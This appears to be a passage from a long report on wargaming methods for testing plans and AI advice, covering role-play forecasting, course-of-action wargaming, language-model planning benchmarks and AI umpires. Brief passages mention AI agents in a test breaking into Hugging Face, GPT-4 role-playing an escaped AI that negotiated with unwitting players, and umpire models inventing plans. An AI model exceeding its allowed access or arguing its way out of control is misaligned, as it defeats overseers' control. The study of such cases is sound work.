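| Average of the six | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The unaided judges made 207 forecasts, the game theorists 99 and the role-playing groups 158. Role-playing was more accurate than unaided judgement in all six conflicts and more accurate than the game theorists in five. The game theorists' lead over the judges depends on the drug company conflict, in which the opposing party, the consumers, took no part in the role-play. *Role Play Works* leaves that conflict out and reports that 28% of the game theorists' forecasts were accurate, compared with 27% of the judges'. The role-players averaged 61% on the same five conflicts.

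Relying on a single run is also risky, because one role-playing group, on average, picked the wrong decision more than a third of the time. In five of Green's six conflicts, a majority of the groups picked the right decision. The exception was the artists' protest, where only 4 of 14 groups were right, though nine of the others chose something similar. Repeating such games need not take much time. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of expert time, including 40 to write the description, while Schneider and Ganz put each SIGMA game at almost 1,000 hours.

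Armstrong argues that accuracy rises with realism, and that acting out a dispute is more realistic than thinking about it. Another possible reason is that a role changes how people read the facts. In an experiment Green cites, participants received identical material about a lawsuit, but those told to represent the complainant estimated a fair judgment differently from those told to represent the defendant. If the real parties had the same biases, role-players would reproduce their mistakes, while a detached judge might forecast badly despite reasoning well.

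### How far the results can be trusted

The sample of game theorists was small and possibly unrepresentative. Green wrote to 558 and received forecasts from 21, who were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Several who declined told him that game theory is not meant for predicting real decisions. Students with some training in game theory read the forecasters' accounts of their methods and rated their use of it at an average of 2.2 out of 10. The study is therefore a better test of game theorists' forecasts than of game theory itself. However, forecasters with more than ten years in the field did slightly worse than the rest.

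The choice of conflicts is a more serious worry, because there were only six and the researchers picked them. Green neither sought nor avoided cases that suited game theory. To meet the objection, he added three conflicts of types that game theorists prefer (Green 2017, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*). Green reported in the 2004 working paper that, across these three and five of the original conflicts, game theorists were right in 31% of forecasts, students using unaided judgement in 32%, and role-players in 62%.

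The follow-up is only partly a replication. Its 105 role-plays may include all 75 from the five original conflicts in which the parties interacted, which would leave only 30 new ones. Armstrong's results also overlap with Green's, because four of Green's first six conflicts came from Armstrong's research. Armstrong had reported that role-playing was right for 56% of 143 predictions in five real situations, compared with 16% of 172 for unaided experts. He later argued, in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, that Green's design had favoured game theory and that the true advantage of role-playing was probably larger. He may be right, but he had developed much of the method and supplied much of the data. The results would be far more convincing if a team with no stake in role-playing repeated the studies on conflicts that somebody else had chosen.

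Hindsight may also have affected the descriptions. Some drew on accounts written after the decision, and an author who knows how a dispute ended may include the details that turned out to matter. All three groups read the same material, so this would probably raise everyone's accuracy more than it would widen the gap between them. The fixed lists also made the task easier because they always included the right answer, whereas in a real crisis the opponent may do something nobody has listed.

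With those reservations, the experiments are better evidence than the historical cases, because Green reported the misses as well as the hits and knew how often guessing would have been right. They support using games for response claims, which are about what the other side will do, at least in disputes between small groups. None of the first six conflicts was a war. The experiments also did not test advice, since Green could check whether role-players predicted the settlement the nurses accepted, but not whether the nurses would have done better without a strike.

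## Playing a plan against enemy reactions: course-of-action wargaming

Course-of-action wargaming starts from a plan, unlike Green's role-plays. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, lists it as the fourth step of planning, after the staff drafts its options and before it compares them.

### The staff procedure

Before play begins, the staff prepare in the order that Small Wars Journal quotes from an older Army manual. They gather their tools, then list the friendly forces, assumptions, critical events, and decision points. Finally, they choose a method of play and a way of recording results. An assumption is something the staff treat as true without knowing whether it is, such as that shipowners will agree to sail. A critical event is one the plan depends on, such as the first convoy's arrival. At a decision point, the commander must choose whether to continue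 with the plan or change it.

Staffs rarely have time to play a whole campaign, so they use a method to choose which parts to play. In Fort Leonard Wood's *War Gaming*, Captain Schuler cites three methods from the Army planning manual of November 2024. With the belt method, staffs play everything in a strip of ground across the whole front. With avenue-in-depth, they follow one line of advance from start to finish, and with the box method, they examine a single critical place in detail. For the blockade, a box around the harbour entrance would be a sensible start.

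The commander also sets the criteria for judging the options in advance. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a chart of that service's planning process, includes them among the inputs to the game. It then divides each turn into moves:

- Action: Blue's players describe what their units will do and what they want to achieve.
- Reaction: the enemy's players describe their response, and the group works out the probable result. Players representing civilians and other groups respond too.
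- Counteraction: Blue identifies what further actions and resources it needs, and changes the plan.

### One event in three moves

Suppose the staff play the arrival of the first convoy under plan A, the escort plan. Their criteria are days of fuel in store, warships needed and exchanges of fire.

For the action, Blue's planner explains that two warships will escort four tankers 240 nautical miles to the harbour at 12 knots, which takes 20 hours. Unloading takes 24 hours and the return voyage another 20, so the round trip is 64 hours. The same warships leave with a new convoy every 72 hours. Each convoy carries four days' fuel, so the island's stock grows by one day's supply with each convoy.

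Red's reaction is to anchor thirty coastguard and fishing boats across the harbour channel and announce a safety inspection, without firing. The tankers stop outside, and the player representing the port says no pilot will board until the channel is clear. The staff's harbour expert estimates clearing it would take 12 hours.

Blue's counteraction is to send the island's tugs, with police aboard, to tow the boats away. The round trip now takes 76 hours, and the warships miss their next departure by four hours. Blue can find a second pair of escorts or send a convoy every four days instead of every three. On the slower schedule, the island receives only as much fuel as it burns, so its stock stops growing. The staff also add a decision point at 12 hours, when the commander must choose whether to wait or withdraw if the boats are still there.

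A recorder enters all this on a synchronisation matrix, a grid of what each unit is doing and when. For large-scale combat, Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, advises American divisions to play at least day by day on this grid and later refine the plan into blocks of two or four hours. The convoy's four-hour delay would be easy to miss on a daily grid.

The staff then play plan B, the inspection plan, in the same way. Marine Corps University's *5-30 COA WG Tips* tells staffs to analyse each option separately and not to compare options during play. Afterwards they compare the options against the criteria in a decision matrix.

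Participants repair a plan as they examine it. Commanders want these repairs, but they complicate a test of AI advice because the plan that reaches the comparison includes tugs and a schedule that the adviser never proposed. A tester should keep the original plan and record each repair and who suggested it.

### What the procedure tests well and badly

Course-of-action wargaming is good at exposing timing and supply problems and missing branches (alternatives prepared in case something changes). The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2019) opens with the story of a battalion that wargamed an attack but skipped the approach to save time. In the exercise, enemy tanks hit the leading company during the approach. The mortars used half their ammunition, and the artillery had to switch targets, which delayed the smoke screen by about 40 minutes. A fuller game could have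 revealed most of this, because staffs already know distances, ammunition loads and firing times.

The procedure is much worse at showing whether the enemy would behave as the players assume. The battalion's executive officer reflects that "the enemy died where and when we wanted it to." In the blockade, the staff can calculate how thirty boats in the channel would affect the schedule, but that isn't evidence that Red would send them.

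The usual ground rules add to this weakness. Marine Corps University tells staffs to use enemy plans developed by their own intelligence officers, and reminds them that the goal is not for the Red cell to win. These rules suit a planning session of a few hours, but not a test of whether a plan can fail. Lack of time limits the testing further. Appleget, Kline and Burks write that a combatant commander's plan gets one wargame at best, which sets the commander's preferred option against the enemy's most likely one. Harrell reports that division staffs often skip wargaming and go straight from drafting a plan to choosing targets.

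The test is weakest when the people who wrote the plan also play the enemy. If they didn't think of the harbour channel while writing the plan, they probably won't think of it when they play Red an hour later. They also know which reactions they have answers for, and they have a reason not to find a fatal flaw, because they would have to start again. Schuler wants thinking opponents who look for weaknesses, as well as chance events, so that the staff have to face questions they would not have asked. A simple improvement is to borrow Red's players from another unit and give them credit for breaking the plan. The same caution applies when the language model that recommended the convoys also writes Red's reactions.

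### Software that writes and checks plans

Software can play a plan many times over, which a staff cannot. A contributor to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* warns that this could lead senior leaders to treat the game as an "electronic oracle" whose results nobody understands.

In an early experiment, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a terrain description, a list of units and extracts from doctrine. The model gave each friendly unit a single order, either to advance to a point or to attack a particular enemy unit. *COA-GPT* then played the plans in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, where the friendly force had to cross a river and seize an objective. The game's built-in AI sent enemy units to fixed positions at the crossings and flew one aviation unit on a fixed patrol.

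A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly loss. Goecks and Waytowich had every version of the system produce five plans and played each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. The expert also lost fewer units, but could give new orders throughout the game, while the model's units had to follow their first order to the end. Goecks and Waytowich called their enemy simplistic. In the staff's terms, the experiment included an action and a scripted reaction but no counteraction.

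Later systems differ most in what they use to represent the enemy. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models by having them write plans for anonymised battles. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans air strikes and tries them against simulated defences. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that compares plans for both sides.

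| System | What it generates | What plays the enemy | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARBENCH, by Li and colleagues | A written plan for each of 136 battles fought since 1945 | Nothing, since the enemy never moves | High marks from three language-model judges |
| IFPV, by Huang and colleagues | Timed orders for bombers and fighters | A language model trained to predict the attackers' movements | Destroying the enemy's command centre |
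| COA-Bench, by Vidra and colleagues | Structured lists of actions, which a program draws at random | A rival plan from a similar program | A higher score than Red's plan, and a win under a simple combat equation |

### Marking plans without an enemy

WARBENCH's judges awarded up to ten points for choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and Li and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.17. In decisions that raised a legal constraint, Claude complied with the laws of war 92% of the time and Llama 31%. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude's score fell to 0.48.

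All three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also contestants, so each helped to mark its own plans. Li and colleagues checked how well models judge by comparing five of them with human experts on 27 cases. The models agreed with the experts 89% of the time on average when they used checklists written by military lawyers, and 71% without them. The check covered legal rulings, so it couldn't show whether a plan would have worked.

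One of the published plans is fluently written but has faults that are easy to miss. Asked to reopen a supply road in a besieged capital, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed scaring rebels off a roof with a false radio warning of attack helicopters, during a dust storm that would have made such an attack impossible. It also turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams and told them to shoot at fuel cans on vehicles, some of which were beside a crowded hospital. Li and colleagues found these faults by reading the plan closely. A staff wargame would probably have caught the problem with the snipers at the first move, because someone would have asked where their rifles would come from.

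### How the choice of enemy changes the result

IFPV divides planning among several language-model agents. One looks for routes, another estimates how each would turn out, and a third writes the orders. A rule-based checker sends back infeasible orders. The defending model then predicts where the aircraft will go and directs its fire accordingly. Blue cannot respond, because Huang and colleagues wanted to measure the plan, not later improvisation. This avoids the problem of plans being repaired during play, but it also removes the counteraction and so penalises plans that rely on adapting.

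IFPV's plans succeeded in 61% of runs against this defender, compared with 49% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's headline improvement of 19.4% is a relative gain from a different experiment, with a simpler opponent called No_Brain that makes no predictions. Success in that experiment rose from 72% for a single-step planner to 86%, a gain of 14 percentage points.

Using a language model as the enemy did not always make the test harder. Huang and colleagues also had the general-purpose model GLM-5 defend against plans by three other models, at two levels of difficulty. GLM-5 stopped fewer attacks than No_Brain in five of the six comparisons and tied with it in the sixth. Gemini's plans for the easier scenarios succeeded every time against GLM-5, compared with 59% of the time against No_Brain and 48% against the specially trained defender. Huang and colleagues did not test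 GLM-5 against its own plans because the result would have been ambiguous.

The choice of enemy can also change which plan looks best. Huang and colleagues tried seven plans against three defenders. Plan 1 was the worst against a defender with no prediction model, succeeding 62% of the time, and the best against one with a conventionally trained model, at 90%. Between the same two defenders, Plan 3 went from best, at 84%, to worst, at 50%. Plan 7 came first against the final defender, which had learned to concentrate on bombers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because every figure for the conventionally trained defender is a multiple of ten, which suggests as few as ten runs per plan. Even so, a tester who used only one of these defenders would have had little reason to doubt that the plan that came first was the best.

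### What a high score means in COA-Bench

Vidra and colleagues varied how hard Red searched for a reply. They kept Blue's plan fixed in each of 50 synthetic scenarios, which ranged from intercepting ships to evacuating civilians. Blue won 92% of the scenarios when Red drew one plan at random, and 82% when Red drew eight and used the highest-scoring one. Testing a plan against more than one reply is sensible, but these percentages are weak evidence about real plans. No language model took part, and the scores leave out most of how two plans interact.

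Each plan receives a quality score, q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r, where e stands for effectiveness, c for cost and r for risk. Blue's advantage is (Blue's q − Red's q + 2) / 4, which equals 0.5 when the plans score the same. The formula has no term for how one plan affects the other, so given the same eight draws, Red would choose the same plan whether Blue sent convoys or inspectors. With eight draws, Blue's average advantage fell from 0.516 to 0.485. Blue's plans hadn't changed, so this means only that Red's average quality score rose by about 0.12. Red's higher-scoring plans need not exploit any weakness in Blue's.

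The win rate comes from a check modeled on Frederick Lanchester's combat equations. In their best-known form, each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the other side's remaining strength. If both sides fight equally well, the difference between the squares of their strengths stays constant. A force of 100 therefore destroys a force of 90 and has about 44 left, the square root of 10,000 − 8,100. Vidra and colleagues first scale each side's combat power by its plan's quality and doctrine scores. If good scores raised Red's 90 to 108, Red would win with about 41 left. Because these scores help decide who wins, the win rate is not independent evidence that high-scoring plans are better. The equation also assumes that the two sides fight, so it cannot represent thirty boats that block a channel without firing.

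The doctrine score comes from a rubric of rough rules based on the US Army's operations manual. It gives marks for features such as a clear objective, supply, risk mitigation and a balance of different arms. Vidra and colleagues warn that their scores may reward plans that experts would reject. A plan can gain marks for balance by including another type of action, even if that action wouldn't help.

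One version of the benchmark comes close to the staff's three moves. Five agents propose plans for Blue, Red agents respond, and an adjudicating program adds actions to the two best proposals to counter Red's strongest response. The program selected a revised plan in 76% of scenarios, but the measured pressure from Red fell by 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The selection formula also favors a high doctrine score, so the program could select a revised plan because of added risk-mitigation measures that did nothing to stop Red.

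## How moves are judged: fixed rules, umpire judgement and matrix arguments

COA-Bench used a formula to calculate what each plan achieved, and the formula had no term for boats that block a channel without firing. A human umpire could have ruled on the boats at once, but another umpire might have ruled differently. A tester has to choose between a formula and an umpire before play, because the choice can change which plan succeeds.

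Wargamers usually name three methods of judging moves. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules set the outcome, often with tables and dice. In free adjudication, the umpire decides the outcome using judgement and experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the umpire may adjust or overrule.

Suppose Blue sends tugs to remove the thirty boats that Red has anchored in the harbour channel. Under a rigid rulebook, the tugs might clear five boats every two hours, so the channel would open after 12 hours. A semi-rigid umpire would start from those 12 hours and might add four because the crews are resisting. A free umpire would have no such figure to start from and might decide that the crews would cut the towlines and keep the channel shut for days.

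### Why Prussian officers gave up their tables

Kriegsspiel began with tables and dice, and later editions added rules to make it more realistic. In treatises of 1873 and 1875, Lieutenant Wilhelm Jacob Meckel complained that the rules stopped umpires from using their expertise, could not cover the variety of real battles, and slowed play with casualty calculations that hardly affected players' decisions. Few officers were willing to learn the rules. This was the most serious problem, because interest in wargaming had surged after Prussia's wars with Austria and France, and the army could not find enough umpires.

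Meckel wanted to keep only the dice and the casualty tables, and in 1876 Verdy du Vernois dropped those too. Officers found his free version easier to learn, but it made each game depend on the umpire's competence. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes a complaint that there was "no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly".

The Prussians used wargames mainly to train officers, and an umpire can do that well even if another umpire would have ruled differently. Their move to free adjudication, which solved a shortage of umpires, is therefore not evidence that judgement is more accurate than tables. Someone testing a plan would want to know which is more accurate.

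### What each method gains and loses

The same fixed rules apply to plan A and plan B, and anyone who doubts a result can look up the rule behind it. But an error in the rules, such as a table that overstates how fast tugs work, affects every run. The rules may also not cover unexpected moves, which are often the ones that defeat a plan.

A free umpire can rule on anything and consider details that no table includes. But the results then depend on what the umpire knows and expects, which is why Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, calls umpires "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers. Critics also find free rulings hard to check when nobody records the reasons.

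Semi-rigid adjudication can combine the strengths of fixed rules and umpire judgement if the umpire departs from the rules only occasionally and records why. An umpire who adjusts every ruling is in practice using free adjudication.

A single game can use different methods for different events, depending on the evidence available. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025), Major Tom Mouat, who commands a British defence wargaming school, separates events such as missile strikes from "unmeasurable" matters such as politics, morale and deeply held beliefs. Trials can measure a missile's reliability, but not the chance that a government will lose its nerve. In the blockade, a table suits the tugs, while whether the shipowners are willing to sail is a matter of judgement.

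### A turn in a matrix game

Matrix games use argument between players to judge matters that can't be measured. In the version Mouat recommends in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020), a player takes one action a turn, and it must have a measurable effect. The facilitator weighs the reasons players give for and against the action, and may count a compelling reason as two points but two or three weak ones together as one. An action succeeds automatically if nobody opposes it; otherwise, dice decide the outcome.

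For the blockade, one turn could go as follows:

- Action: Red announces that any company whose tankers join a convoy will lose access to Red's ports.
- Intended effect: at least half the tanker owners withdraw within a week.
- Reasons for: the owners earn far more from Red's ports than from the island, and they can withdraw without asking any government.
- Reason against: the allies could promise to cover the owners' losses.
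- Odds: an action with evenly balanced reasons needs 7 or more on two six-sided dice, which is a 58% chance. Here the reasons for outnumber the reasons against by one, so Red adds one to the roll. A 6 is now enough, and the chance rises to 72%.
- Die roll: the dice show 5, which the bonus raises to 6, one short of the 7 that Red needs. The owners stay, and the reason against explains why: the allies have promised to cover their losses.

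Dice give the same chances every time, but the facilitator must judge how much each reason counts. If the facilitator had thought the allies' promise worth two points, Red's chance would have fallen from 72% to 58%.

The starting odds also favour whoever is acting. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias" and accepts it because he designs his games to produce a credible story. In a test, the bias would make any plan that needs many actions look better than it is, so a tester should use his alternative, which splits the rolls of 7 to give an even chance. Automatic success is a bigger problem, since a step in the plan can succeed just because nobody in the room knows enough to object.

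Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, often uses matrix games, but its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) lists several weaknesses in using them for analysis. Adjudicators making rapid decisions can judge similar actions differently, even within one game. Play drifts towards the topics the players know best. Most games give every actor equal weight, which exaggerates the importance of minor ones. Confident speakers gain an advantage because players argue in front of a group.

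Dstl's response was *Contested*, a matrix-style game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's chance of success and its effects. Experts reviewed these outcomes and playtesters tried them, so they were checked more carefully than an umpire's rulings can be during play. The booklet still contains human judgement, because its designers wrote the outcomes to steer play towards some kinds of situation and away from others. A sponsor can see and change those choices, but if a tester leaves them as they are, they will bias the test of a plan.

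### Taking the odds from everyone in the room

For high-level policy and analytical games, Mouat prefers to take the odds from the whole group, a method he calls estimative probability. After the arguments, everyone present, including people with no role in the game, chooses a card showing a chance of success. They choose without discussion and reveal their cards together, so nobody can copy the most senior officer. The facilitator combines the cards into a single figure and rolls percentage dice.

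Suppose five people judge Red's port threat and show cards of 10%, 50%, 70%, 70% and 90%. The median, or middle value, is 70%, so the threat works on a roll of 70 or less. The mean would be 58%, because the 10% card pulls it down. In 2020, Mouat preferred the median or the most common card, mainly because both are quicker to find than a mean. A 2023 edition of his guide, which Epstein cites, recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, to limit the effect of extreme estimates. It also tells facilitators to record how widely the estimates varied.

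The median can discard the best-informed opinion. If the person who showed 10% runs a shipping company and the other four are naval officers, the group should hear the reasons before anyone rolls. Dstl also warns that the cards can reinforce group-think. Revealing them together prevents copying, but doesn't help if everybody already holds the same mistaken belief. Competitive players may also choose odds that suit their own side, and Mouat suggests it may be necessary to stop them voting on their own arguments.

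### Judging the same moves again on the same dice

Epstein, who founded a consultancy that runs wargames, used AI umpires to measure how much the choice of method matters in practice, and published the results in October 2026. The exercise was about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each game had seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, and six turns, each representing a month. There were nine games of 42 actions each, for a total of 378.

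Every action came from a script that also stated its odds and the reasons for and against it. The umpire set a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. Epstein then kept the actions and the rolls and changed only the adjudication, using four methods:

- Rigid: a formula turned the player's stated odds into a difficulty, and the reasons for and against into a modifier.
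- Semi-rigid: an AI umpire started from the formula and could adjust the result within limits, giving its reasons.
- Free: an AI umpire set the difficulty from its own view and treated the player's odds as one more claim.
- Panel: four AI models from different developers ruled separately as free umpires, and the median of their odds decided, in an adaptation of Mouat's method.

In one case, a player gave an action a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The formula subtracts the stated odds from 100, divides by five and adds one, which gives a difficulty of 9. A +2 modifier brought the total to 12, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling as a free umpire, set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the same roll failed.

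Under the rules, the action had a 70% chance of success, since it needed a roll of 7 or more, while Gemini had given it 45%. The two rulings lead to different outcomes only on rolls from 7 to 11, or one time in four. Counting changed outcomes therefore understates how often umpires disagree about the odds.

### How often the same umpire changed its ruling

An AI umpire can rule differently when it judges the same moves again, so some outcomes would change even if the method did not. Epstein measured the share of outcomes that change this way, called the noise floor, for Gemini and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The last row of the table shows what happened when one model replaced the other.

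| Comparison | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 ruling again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro ruling again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Under free adjudication, most of the disagreement between the two models would also have appeared if either model had ruled twice on the same moves. Switching models added about three percentage points to the noise under either method, and nine games are too few to confirm that increase. The choice between semi-rigid and free adjudication made a much clearer difference to an umpire's consistency.

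These rates matter more when several rulings decide a game. If six rulings are crucial and each changes independently, all six would stay the same 83% of the time with a noise floor of 3%, but only 38% of the time with a noise floor of 15%.

Starting from a rulebook predictably made the umpires more consistent, but they did not simply copy it. Under semi-rigid adjudication, Gemini kept the difficulty set by the formula in 93% of its rulings and Opus in only 16%, yet Opus was more consistent.

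### Similar totals, different winners

The panel changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes therefore rose only slightly, from 271 under the rules to 279 under the panel. A test of advice cannot treat such changes as cancelling out. If an umpire lets a press statement succeed and a convoy fail, instead of the reverse, the island runs out of fuel even though the number of successes is the same.

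Findings that depended on fewer rulings changed more easily. The finding that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work depended on the 15 rulings mentioned earlier. It appeared in six of the nine games under the rules and in all nine under the panel. The finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games under every umpire's first set of rulings, and in eight when Gemini ruled again as a free umpire. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a finding before debating which umpire to use, but the pattern is only a hypothesis because it comes from four findings.

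The panel did not give a useful warning about doubtful cases. Epstein had predicted that outcomes would change more often when the members' estimates were far apart. The panel's outcomes differed from the rulebook's in 10.5% of cases with a wide spread of estimates and 9.1% of cases with a narrow one. However, the panel never ruled twice on the same action, so a wide spread might still show where it would change its own ruling. Members could also answer "not sure", as in some of Mouat's voting methods, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

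### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows how much rulings vary but not which ones were right. No human wargamers have ruled on the same actions, although Epstein plans to have two judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. Until then, the case for semi-rigid adjudication is that it was more repeatable, which doesn't show that its rulings were accurate, since an umpire who always overrates convoys would have a noise floor of zero.

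The rulebook was also unusual because its formula started from the player's own odds, whereas traditional rigid adjudication uses tables that do not depend on what a player claims. The players' stated odds averaged 58.5%, but the average chance of success under the rules was 74.3%. The formula reproduces the stated odds until a modifier is applied, so the modifier, which rises with every reason in favour that a player lists, must account for the extra 16 percentage points or so.

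A tester should not copy this rule for AI advice, because an AI adviser that writes Blue's moves, estimates their odds and lists many advantages would be helping to set its own score. The semi-rigid umpires started from the same formula, so some of their consistency may have come from accepting players' claims.

The players were scripted, so they never reacted to a ruling. In a live game, one changed outcome in the first turn could alter every later move, and this design cannot measure that effect. All nine games used a single scenario and shared much of their text. The AI umpires were shown less of the game than a human umpire would see. Their repeat rulings came six weeks after the originals, and their developers may have updated the models in between, which would inflate the noise floor. Epstein's consultancy built the exercise and could profit from wider use of these methods, so it would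 be valuable for someone else to repeat the study with another scenario.

### Language models as umpires in practice

The US Army War College has used language models to help human umpires. Its three-day exercise, Pacific Strategy, covers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each student team briefs the faculty and submits a written plan of five to ten pages with a map. The faculty discuss the main results, then have a model compare the two plans, recommend an outcome, and write a timeline and an intelligence report. Students receive a short briefing immediately and the detailed report within 30 to 60 minutes.

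The faculty decided the outcome of large battles themselves and left the model to estimate losses. In one game, the model's report described a failed southern landing in which about 70% of two amphibious brigades were lost. Instructors checked every report and corrected invented details. According to War Room, the participating faculty considered the trial a success, but the article does not compare the speed or quality of the rulings with those of human umpires working alone.

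Two features of the exercise suited a class but would make a test unreliable. The faculty gave the model no criteria for choosing an outcome, so it used its own, including how well each plan worked with allies. The faculty also adjusted some outcomes to meet training objectives, such as making students commit resources to recovering a disabled ship. Security was also a problem because the government's tool kept freezing and the groups switched to commercial systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The article calls for a capable model on a closed network.

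An earlier system, Snow Globe, let a language model run the whole game. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) told the umpire to combine both sides' plans into a story of what happened next and to include unexpected consequences. The umpire's most common faults were repeating itself from move to move and inventing plans the players had not made. Inventing plans is especially damaging in a test of advice, because an umpire that adds orders to Blue's plan is judging a different plan.

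To check whether outcomes changed with the players' instructions, Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one of the 20 runs where both leaders had orders to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of the 20 where both had permission to start one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence about the umpire because language models both wrote the plans and judged them.

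Models can also influence an umpire when they take part as players. *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (2024), by Griffin and Riggs, describes an online game in which GPT-4 played an escaped AI system. The six human players did not know that a model was playing. GPT-4 negotiated privately with them and supported its actions with good arguments. This was a single game, but it points to a problem with matrix adjudication. An action's odds of success depend on the arguments made for it, so a model that argues well can raise the odds of a plan that is no better than before.

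*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a way to test an AI umpire for this weakness, using a horror role-playing game. The umpire must decide whether an action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically. The test keeps the intended action the same but changes its wording from neutral to, for example, an appeal to authority or false logic, and compares the umpire's rulings with a human's. A wargame tester could do the same by submitting Red's port threat in plain and in persuasive wording. If the umpire's odds changed by more than they usually vary, the umpire would be rewarding style.

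### Choosing a method and reporting it

Professionals have not settled on one method. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports talks on both computer simulation and free adjudication by experts, and one talk was titled "Leaving the Matrix Behind". The kind of claim being tested is a better guide to choosing a method than a general preference.

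Semi-rigid adjudication is probably the best choice for comparing convoys with inspections. The same written rules apply to both plans, and the umpire can still judge a move that the rules don't cover. The rules should be based on outside evidence, not on either side's stated odds, and the umpire should record a reason for every departure from them. Where possible, the umpire should rule without knowing which plan the AI adviser recommended.

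Free or matrix adjudication suits a search for flaws better than fixed rules do, because it lets Red try moves that no rulebook anticipated. Inconsistent rulings do less harm in such a search, since the tester will check any flaw against evidence from outside the game.

Epstein also recommends separating what staff can calculate from what an umpire must judge, and stating how much of the final score depends on judgement. In the blockade, staff can calculate the fuel stock from deliveries and consumption, while an umpire decides whether the shipowners withdraw. Even a small share of judgement can decide the result when success depends on a threshold. If the umpire rules that the owners withdraw, no fuel arrives and plan A fails, even if the staff's calculations are correct.

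Whatever the method, readers need to know how the umpire reached the rulings. Epstein proposes that every AI-judged exercise publish an adjudication statement, which for a wargame would disclose:

- the method, how far the umpire could depart from the rules, and whether "not sure" was an allowed answer
- the exact model and version, its settings, and the software through which it ran
- the full rules or instructions, and the order in which the umpire saw the moves
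- how often a different umpire would have changed the outcome
- how much of the final result depended on judgement
- how many rulings a human checked, who did so, and how often they disagreed
- how many rulings each conclusion depends on
- the noise floor

Most of these items come from records that the staff should already keep. To measure the noise floor, the umpire has to judge the same moves a second time, which takes little effort with an AI umpire. Human umpires may remember their first rulings, so a second human umpire is often the more practical check. Epstein's own statement reports no human check. It also omits the exact model versions and settings, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the rulings.

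## Choosing human players: what large game experiments show

Epstein's players followed a script, so their moves stayed the same while the umpires changed. In a live game, the players' decisions determine what happens to a plan, and different people may make different ones. If one group plays the escort plan and another plays the inspection plan, a difference between the two results could come from the plans or only from the players.

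Researchers who study crises deal with this through experimental wargaming. They have many groups play the same scenario, randomly vary one feature, and compare the groups' decisions. Because chance determines which version each group gets, the two sets of players will be alike on average if there are enough of them, even in ways nobody measured. A difference in decisions too large to be luck must then come from the varied feature.

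### Teams in a scripted crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game that 580 people played in 115 teams, at venues from Norway to Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had seized one of its regions. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams chose from sixteen actions and explained their plans in writing.

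The games differed in who had a cyber weapon. Some teams learned that they could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some that the neighbour could disable theirs, some both, and some neither. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams that had only the weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those that had both the weapon and the vulnerability, but none of the teams without the weapon did. Many scholars had instead expected the fear of losing one's own weapons to cause early nuclear use.

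These percentages represent only about ten teams. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that every team that used nuclear weapons also had the cyber weapon is below one in 500, so the cyber weapon probably did matter. The gap between 21% and 11% is about three teams and could easily be luck.

Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) used far fewer players, 28 people with military experience divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that lost an aircraft with its crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams recommending a strike were the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 military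 officers about a similar incident. They also chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

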